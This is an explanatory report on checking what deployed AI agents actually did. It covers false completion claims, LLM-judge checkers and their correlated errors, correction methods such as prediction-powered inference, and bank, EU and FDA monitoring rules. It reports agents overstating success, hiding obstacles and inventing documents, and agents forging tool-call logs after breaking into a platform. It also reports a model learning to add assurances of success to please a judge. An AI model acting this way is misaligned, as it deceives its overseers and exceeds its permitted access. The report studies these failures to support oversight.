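|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Whether the work was complete, covered the promised conditions or had the promised effect | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it hung |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A number, an action or a test result | The report counted 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
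| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The cause of a problem, or a rule about how software behaves | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The source, object or version that the evidence concerned | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Many of these reports described real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. In another, the agent reported that a new version was live and healthy based on a health check of the old version. An end-state check could lead to the same mistakes if it covered only whether tests passed or a service was healthy. It has to cover the version the user asked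 for, in the place they asked for it.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, and so most of the time users spent reading and checking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

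Yang and colleagues' average costs cover only errors that somebody noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe kinds of agent failure the hardest to notice. The most expensive false reports may therefore be missing from the averages.

### Missed evidence of failure

Agents often report success even when they could easily discover that they failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered seven websites to malfunction and gave agents 519 tasks on them. A competent user could notice each fault and work around it. For example, some sites confirmed a change without saving it, which an agent could discover by rereading the record. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this fault. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return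 for a purchase, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order.

Across all the faults, in 75% of the failures that the researchers could classify for six agents working from the text of web pages, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. Agents would presumably make fewer false reports on ordinary websites than on these sabotaged ones. But the faults lowered the agents' pass rates by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 10 points for people on their first attempt at 140 of the tasks.

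In experiments with robots, the images an agent had received often already showed evidence of failure. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%.

For 23 of the tasks, the researchers showed the last camera images from these attempts to a model that had not taken part. It recognised the failure behind 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the model judging the images was another copy of the same model, so Codex could probably have recognised many of these failures itself. In most cases, Codex had claimed completion without looking again.

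Telling agents when a single grasp or placement had failed made little difference to how often they claimed to have completed a task they had failed. They did so in 81.2% of failures, down from 87.5%, in a test with only 60 attempts per condition. An agent can also succeed at each step and still fail the task. In a test on a real robot, for example, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and wrongly declared the task complete.

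Agents can also finish a task and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the final state and the final report separately in 1,000 simulated household tasks. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each achieved the required state in about 40% of tasks. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37% of all tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17%, often because it kept going until it ran out of steps. An operator that relied on such reports might repeat completed work, for example by paying a refund twice.

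### Getting agents to disclose obstacles

Some AI developers publish their own tests of this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic also scores false completion claims in the system cards (reports of test results) for its Claude 5 models.

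Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, found that instructions had a similar effect on older models. They gave agents broken tools, irrelevant files and requests for documents that did not exist. When a requested document did not exist, agents invented it in 45% of tasks on average, although GPT-5 never did. Three models hid a problem in 64–83% of tasks, and explicit instructions to be honest reduced this to 25–50%.

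The researchers also gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. When the software for reading files was broken, the tool reduced the share of unreported failures from 92.5% to 25%. When the software for downloading files was missing, the share fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

Changes to training have not solved the problem either. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that three GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. An operator should therefore instruct the agent to report obstacles, but can't treat a report that mentions none as evidence that there were none.

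### Why the percentages are not comparable

In the robot study, the rate of false completion claims depends heavily on the denominator. In 100 typical attempts, Claude Code claimed completion about 95 times and failed about 30 times. It claimed completion in about 25 of the failed attempts. These false claims make up 82% of the failures, 26% of the completion claims and 25% of all attempts.

The next table expresses the main results both ways where the published figures allow it.

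| Study | What it counted | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline | Claims of completion that the database contradicted | 45% | 10% |
| Advani, phone company | The same | 3% | 0.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review, or silence about a gap | 80% | 55% |
| Yin and colleagues | Runs declared finished with a required change missing | 75% | 44% |
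| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | False claims of completion | 82% | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Not measured | 37% |

The last column is closer to what an operator needs, but its figures are not comparable either. Yin and colleagues sabotaged their websites, and Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that invite skipping. Yang and colleagues counted a report as faulty if it contained any unfaithful claim, even a wrong number in a report on work that had otherwise succeeded. The 162 faulty reports contained at least 319 unfaithful claims. The researchers could settle roughly 2,500 claims in the whole sample, so at least 13% of those were unfaithful.

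Mittal and colleagues analysed 6,623 AI agent failures that users described in Reddit posts. In 10.3% of them, the agent reported an action it had never taken. This figure is a share of the problems people posted about, not of all agents' reports.

An operator that tracks false claims of success only as a share of failures may also mistake an improvement for a decline. Suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and claims success in 80 of those failures, or 40%. A newer version fails only 50 of 1,000 and claims success in 40 of them, or 80%. The share has doubled even though half as many customers are wrongly told that their task succeeded.

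### End states and independent logs

An operator should base its completion figures on actual results, not on the agent's reports. Suppose an insurer's agent has 1,000 approved payments to make in a week. The agent reports that 980 went through and 20 failed, but the bank's records show only 950 payments. The completion rate is 95%, not 98%, and 30 customers are waiting for money that the insurer thinks it has sent. The insurer can identify them by matching claim numbers against the bank's records.

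Yin and colleagues define success by listing what must change and what must stay the same, then comparing both lists with the website's stored data. Operators can do the same. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four or marks a sixth message as well. The insurer could require that each approved customer receives the right amount once and nobody else receives anything. After the payments have settled, the insurer should check this in the bank's records, not its own claims database.

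The operator needs logs to answer other questions, such as which files an agent read. Logs can also show whether an agent broke procedure while reaching the right end state. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes on tau2-bench's predecessor involved a breach of procedure, such as a skipped policy check. A useful log records every tool call, what it returned, when it happened, and the version of the file or program involved.

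The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write this log, and the agent's account must have no permission to add to, change or delete it. Otherwise the agent could forge entries. Smyth and colleagues recount that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Records from outside services, such as the bank or the company that hosts the code, provide a further check because neither the agent nor its operator controls them.

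Work reports can still help operators decide what to check, especially if operators require agents to cite evidence for each claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the faulty plugin could have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, and that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

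## Using a second model to check the first

Somebody has to compare a work report with the evidence it cites, but people can't do this for every case. The insurer's expert reads only 400 of the 20,000 claims each month. A model checker, a second AI model that judges the first one's output, could read them all. Researchers often call it an LLM judge.

To check the first model independently, the second model needs its own evidence, such as the original claim file, and must make its mistakes on different cases. The operator decides what the second model reads but has much less control over which cases it gets wrong.

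Suppose the insurer has a second model decide every claim from the original file, and this model is also wrong on 2% of claims. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 2% of 2%, or 8 claims a month. They would disagree about the first model's other 392 errors, and a person could look into those. But if the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of claims that both models get wrong is:

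p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model has an error rate p of 0.02 and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both models are wrong on 0.8% of claims, or about 165. When the only choices are to pay or refuse, two wrong models always agree, so a person who reviewed only disagreements would miss all 165.

### How often models make the same mistake

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. Some overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more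 accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marking model, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own, and it gave more accurate models scores that were too low. An operator that uses a less accurate model to check a more accurate one should therefore expect many false alarms.

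Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was about as high between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right just 66% of the time.

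Adding more judges also helps less than it seems to. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

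Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each of its members, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Voting probably helps when the judges are about equally good and does harm when several weaker ones can outvote the best. The judges' errors in *SynthAVE* had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

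### Whether models favour their own work

A model that checks its own output may be too lenient, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a reply avoids commas or code passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, some judge models were more than 50% more likely to mark it as passing if it was their own.

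GPT-5 had the most extreme result, being 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code on programming tests as faulty code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge this accurate passes little faulty code from other models, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference on the reply-writing tests but did not remove it.

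When a model judge rates its own wrong answers highly, favouritism may not be the main cause. A model that misunderstands a question will probably also struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by taking questions that the judge had answered badly and replacing its answer with another model's equally bad one. About half of the earlier self-preference findings they rechecked were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained in other cases, and most of the models they tested are now old.

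*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were in fact better. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models chose them more often than weak models chose theirs.

The right remedy depends on why the checker accepts wrong answers. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a checker that can't tell the answer is wrong. A fresh look at the evidence can help in that case. In Bai and colleagues' robot study, a second copy of Codex's model spotted most of Codex's false claims. But that test covered only failed attempts, so it does not show how often the copy would have rejected a successful one.

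### Two tests with very different results

Advani and Yang and colleagues both tested model checkers on agents' reports, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed customer service tasks, and measured the judges by AUROC, also called AUC. This is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. With the message included, the same model scored 0.58. The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdict changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

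Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a work report into claims and compare each one with the records of the agent's work. They tested it on 419 real reports and compared it with simply asking the same model to find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, about 13 points higher than the simpler method's. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for faithful claims.

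The two studies' scores can be compared on one scale, AUROC. For a checker that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful claims it flags and the share of faithful claims it passes. FaithDetector flagged 87.0% of unfaithful claims and passed 97.8% of faithful ones. With the plain request, the shares were 59.7% and 95.8%.

| | Advani's best judge | Plain request | FaithDetector |
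|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Had the agent's tool records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Are there any unfaithful claims? | Do the records support each claim? |
| Source of the right answer | Final state of the database | People who read the records | People who read the records |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

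Access to records can't explain the differences, because all three checkers had it. A newer model may explain part of the gap between 0.64 and 0.78. It can't explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.92, because both of those checkers used GPT-6 Astra.

The difference between the questions probably matters too. Advani's judges had to decide whether the database ended up in the right state, which could mean applying an airline's refund rules. Yang and colleagues' checkers only had to check whether the records supported what the agent had written. But Advani also gave some judges the full task specification, and the best score with it was 0.63, so the judges must have had other difficulties besides not knowing the right result.

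Claim-by-claim comparison is the most likely reason FaithDetector did better than the plain request, which missed 40% of the unfaithful claims. But FaithDetector also had a list of common types of false claim, and Yang and colleagues did not test the two features separately. They acknowledge that the human labels may share errors with the detector. Advani's labels are less likely to have this problem because they depend on the database.

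Advani's other result, a best AUROC of 0.54 on the AppWorld tasks, is weaker evidence against model checkers than it seems, because all 200 runs had failed and the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time and score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, are more worrying because they mean it tended to rate falsely reported failures as more complete than admitted ones.

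Advani recommends a much simpler detector, which counts words and word pairs. It reached 0.83 on new customer service tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and nearly half of the judge's, so a judge that flagged 10% of its runs could find at most about a fifth of the false successes.

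### Correcting the checker's count

An operator can't simply report the share of cases that a checker flags. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong decisions that the checker flags, and specificity, Sp, is the share of correct decisions that it passes. If the true error rate is p, the share it flags is:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose the insurer's checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 320 of the month's 400 wrong decisions and 980 of the 19,600 correct ones. That is 1,300 flags, or 6.5% of all claims, and only about a quarter of the flagged decisions are wrong.

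An expert who read all 1,300 flagged claims would still find 320 wrong decisions, compared with about 26 in 1,300 random claims. To estimate the error rate, the insurer can use the same correction as for its human reviewers' mistakes, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives by solving the equation above for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.02

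The estimated error rate is very sensitive to the checker's specificity. If the true specificity were 0.96, the checker would flag 5.5% of claims, and an insurer that still assumed 0.95 would estimate an error rate of only 0.7%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that includes this uncertainty. If the insurer estimates the checker's sensitivity and specificity from 400 randomly chosen claims that its expert has read, the margin is about 2.9 percentage points. The expert's 400 verdicts alone would give a margin of 1.4 points. The insurer would therefore get a better estimate by ignoring the checker, unless it had far more human labels from earlier months and could assume that the checker's error rates had not changed.

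The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies any errors in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can then be worse than no correction. If the operator uses the same sensitivity and specificity figures for two models, it can even lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

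### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the checker's verdicts on every case with people's verdicts on a few, without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

1. The checker marks every decision as right or wrong.
2. People check a random sample of the same decisions without seeing the checker's verdicts.
3. The operator calculates the sample's error rate from the people's verdicts, calculates it again from the checker's, and subtracts the checker's figure from the people's.
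4. The operator adds this gap to the checker's error rate for all cases.

Suppose the insurer's checker flags 6.5% of all claims. In a random sample of 400, it flags 30, or 7.5%, and the expert finds 9 errors, or 2.25%. The expert's rate is 5.25 points lower than the checker's, so the estimate for all claims is 6.5 − 5.25 = 1.25%. The true rate is 2%, so the expert's 2.25% was closer. The sample contained more of the checker's false alarms than usual, and the method overcorrected for them.

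A refined version called PPI++, which Fiedler describes, gives the checker less influence when its verdicts are poor:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (checker's rate for all cases − checker's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the checker. The operator chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. For this checker the best value is about 0.24, which gives 2.25 + 0.24 × (6.5 − 7.5) = 2.01%. The insurer would have to estimate λ from the sample, and that estimate would be rough because there are only nine errors.

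The next table compares 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for this checker and a much better one. All figures assume 400 human checks and a true error rate of 2%.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
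| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.2 | 0.7 |

With PPI++ and the weaker checker, the expert's 400 checks give an estimate about as precise as 490 checks would without a checker, which saves less than a fifth of the work. With the better checker, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,340 checks without a checker.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a checker is no more capable than the model it checks, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The better checker in the table can save more than that because it is wrong on only 0.7% of claims, compared with 2% for the insurer's model. An operator that already uses the best available model will struggle to find such a checker, unless it can give the checker better evidence than the first model had.

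### When the checker's error rates change

A checker can also become less accurate over time. Suppose the insurer's checker still applies the old 14-day rule after the court ruling that made 400 more refusals wrong each month. The claims and the checker haven't changed, so the checker still flags 1,300 claims, and the corrected count still gives an error rate of 2%, although the true rate is now 4%. The checker's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to about 43% because it accepts nearly all of the new errors.

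An expert who knew about the ruling would find about 16 errors in a fresh sample of 400 claims, and prediction-powered inference would then estimate the error rate at about 4%. It would not give that estimate if the insurer reused the expert's verdicts from before the ruling.

The checker's error rates can also change when the operator replaces the model it checks. Fiedler had Google's Gemma 4 31B mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 4's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. A checker from Mistral showed a similar difference, so leniency towards a related model can't be the whole explanation. Advani's word-counting detector had an AUROC of only 0.73 when trained on agents from 2024 and tested on newer ones.

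Training a model to satisfy a checker can cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model that simulates software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a model judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

An operator therefore needs new human labels regularly and whenever it changes either model. Sensitivity takes the longest to measure because wrong decisions are rare. The insurer's monthly samples contain about 96 errors in a year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points if the sensitivity stays the same all year. Planted errors, like those the insurer uses to test its staff, would give a faster estimate, but only for kinds of error that somebody has already discovered.

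## Surveys of monitoring practice and official guidance

At three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April and May 2025, some of the people who monitor AI systems said they lack the human labels these checks depend on. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers on monitoring into themes. By NIST's count, the participants included staff of more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of more than 250.

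### What practitioners find difficult

Participants complained that they lacked good ground truth datasets. Rao and colleagues support this by citing Dolin and colleagues on labels that arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive, so the two papers are not independent evidence of the problem.

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. One also asked how drift monitoring is affected when operators respond to it quickly. If the insurer adjusted its model every time the refusal rate rose, the rate would stay level, and anyone who looked at the figures later could not tell whether the system had been stable or had needed constant correction.

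Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline. They wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction, and some were unsure what an operator should do after an alarm.

User feedback was another difficulty. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, a form of reporting bias. Employers also can't monitor AI use they don't know about, such as when staff ask a chatbot work questions through a personal account.

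Several participants mentioned cost, especially for long agent tasks and for checks that need a person. One said that a company has little reason to build monitoring features if its customers won't pay for them. Another described waiting months for approval of a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

The survey identifies problems that practitioners perceive but doesn't measure how common they are. People named many gaps and barriers because NIST asked for them, and nobody counted how many organisations had each problem. Many participants may not run AI systems at all. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers, and only about 42 said they worked for deployers or distribution platforms. Some chose more than one role.

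The papers are not a random sample either, because Rao and colleagues began with 23 and added others by following citations and participants' suggestions. Participants talked relatively more than the papers did about how people interact with AI systems, and relatively less about security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting this interaction, but the difference could also come from who attended and which papers the attendees recommended. The interviews and case studies that Leest and colleagues collected, in which practitioners complained of alert fatigue, have a similar limit.

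Counting documents comes closer to measuring how common a practice is. The finding that 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). The review covered the public approval documents for 692 devices and found a prospective study for surveillance after release for about 62 of the devices (9.0%).

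This finding is narrower than the usual summary suggests, because a manufacturer may monitor its device without saying so in the public document, and a study the document describes may never produce results. The figure is also going out of date, since the review covered approvals up to 2023 and the FDA's list had passed 1,200 devices by mid-2025.

### Guidance for US banks

US banks have had official guidance on checking models against outcomes since 2011. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance (SR 11-7) with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

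The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The cover letter to the old guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), described that guidance as something for supervisors to use when assessing banks.

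SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that answers customers or an agent that issues refunds. Each bank has to choose its own controls for the excluded systems.

The OCC (2011), which regulates national banks, issued the old text jointly with the Federal Reserve. That text was more specific on several points, including back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it.

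| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Overrides | Examine the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Outcomes that take years | Back-test, and watch early-warning measures in the meantime | No specific advice |
| Tests during development | No substitute for back-testing | One possible form of outcomes analysis |

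The last row may matter most. A bank could test a model on old data before release, call this outcomes analysis, and stay within the wording of SR 26-2 without learning anything about changes after release. But the separate advice on ongoing monitoring should discourage it from stopping there.

The 2011 text treated overrides as a sign that a model was not performing as intended or had limitations, and said a high override rate often meant the model needed revision. That inference can be unreliable, since the research on bail judges found that most of their overrides made decisions worse. But the same passage told banks to track how overrides performed.

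The new text does not mention overrides. It recommends using outcomes to evaluate expert judgment, but only where that judgment is part of a model's design, which would not cover a loan officer who rejects the model's advice. The regulators may simply have wanted a shorter and more general document, but a bank could now stop keeping override records without departing from the guidance.

An explanation would not count as outcomes analysis under either text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces SR 26-2 in full, mentions measures of interpretability only as a way to assess a model's design. The 2011 text calls a model's developer an important source of information, but not an objective or sufficient one for judging the model's quality. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model's explanation of its own work.

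### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and it divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system, so it is usually the operator. The duties described here apply to high-risk systems, such as those that make credit decisions or assess job candidates.

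The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the current text of the provider's main duty. A provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

Article 72 therefore requires more than a plan, but it doesn't mention error rates, random samples or ground truth. The Act's requirements cover accuracy, so a provider would struggle to show that a credit model still met them without knowing which borrowers had repaid. The provider could still argue that measuring drift is enough until repayment data is available.

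Often only the deployer knows the outcomes. A lender, for example, can see which borrowers defaulted, but the company that sold it the model cannot. Article 72 mentions data from deployers only as something providers may receive. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must monitor a system's operation and report risks and incidents, but an ordinary default would probably not count as either.

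Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A lender that defines default over 12 months could not match the model's outputs with the outcomes if it deleted its logs after six. However, under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, which for a credit model arguably means more than a year. The same article treats financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law, so whether a European bank has to measure outcomes depends on those rules.

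Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for the most urgent cases, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports, which it announced in its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours and warns companies against altering logs.

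An incident report, unlike the monitoring plan, concerns an outcome, because it is made only after something harmful has happened. But like a complaint, it depends on somebody noticing the harm, so counting reports does not give the error rate.

### When the European duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. Deployers' duties to monitor systems and keep logs now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The legislators said they delayed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

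The position of providers is less clear. The postponement covers only three sections of the Act, which do not include the articles on post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats these two duties as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections contain both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. Until those requirements apply, it is hard to see what a provider would measure its system against.

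Some systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A credit model released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt even if drift in its borrowers' circumstances raised its error rate, because its design would not have changed.

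The amendments also loosened the rules for monitoring plans. The original Act allowed the Commission to impose a standard template. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply.

The Act deals with explanations separately from monitoring, in Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A lender that gave every refused applicant a clear explanation would still have to do all of its monitoring.

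### The FDA and medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused, as well as some malfunctions, whether or not the devices use AI. The FDA can order studies of particular devices after their release, but it has not generally required manufacturers to keep measuring how accurate their AI is.

In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers that choose to monitor performance to control risk to describe their plans when they apply for approval. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The FDA said these questions did not set new regulatory expectations. The hypothesis tests that Dolin and colleagues propose could be one answer for hospitals that can get the necessary labels.

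### Flexible or fixed rules

The table shows how far each text goes towards requiring evidence of outcomes.

| Text | Binding? | Does it require outcomes to be measured? | Would an explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (replaced) | No | Recommended, with back-testing | No |
| SR 26-2 | No | Recommended, in a form the bank chooses | Only as part of assessing the design |
| AI Act, providers' monitoring | Yes | Requires a plan and performance data, without specifying outcomes | No |
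| AI Act, deployers' monitoring | Yes | Requires monitoring and logs, without specifying outcomes | No |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Yes | Only known serious harm | No |
| FDA, incident reports | Yes | Only known deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No |
| FDA, draft guidance of 2025 | No | Suggests a plan in some cases | No |

The argument for flexible rules is that AI systems differ widely, for example in label delay and number of cases. A requirement to check 400 cases a month would suit the insurer but would be impossible for a small hospital with only a few relevant patients a year. US regulators make this argument for banks, and EU legislators gave the same reason for dropping the compulsory template.

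Fixed rules can also become outdated. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who think standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year. A fixed number that stays in use can also do harm, as the customary alarm level for the population stability index does.

The case for fixed rules is that operators who choose their own measures can pick ones that make them look good. Outsiders then can't compare systems, a problem they already have with Waymo's competitors. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and often keep relevant information secret. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easiest to get. Under a flexible rule, an operator might track refusal rates and response times for years without checking whether the system's decisions were right.

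Participants also objected to fixed targets because a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet a target for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a regulator required an override rate below 2%, managers could achieve it by making the override form longer.

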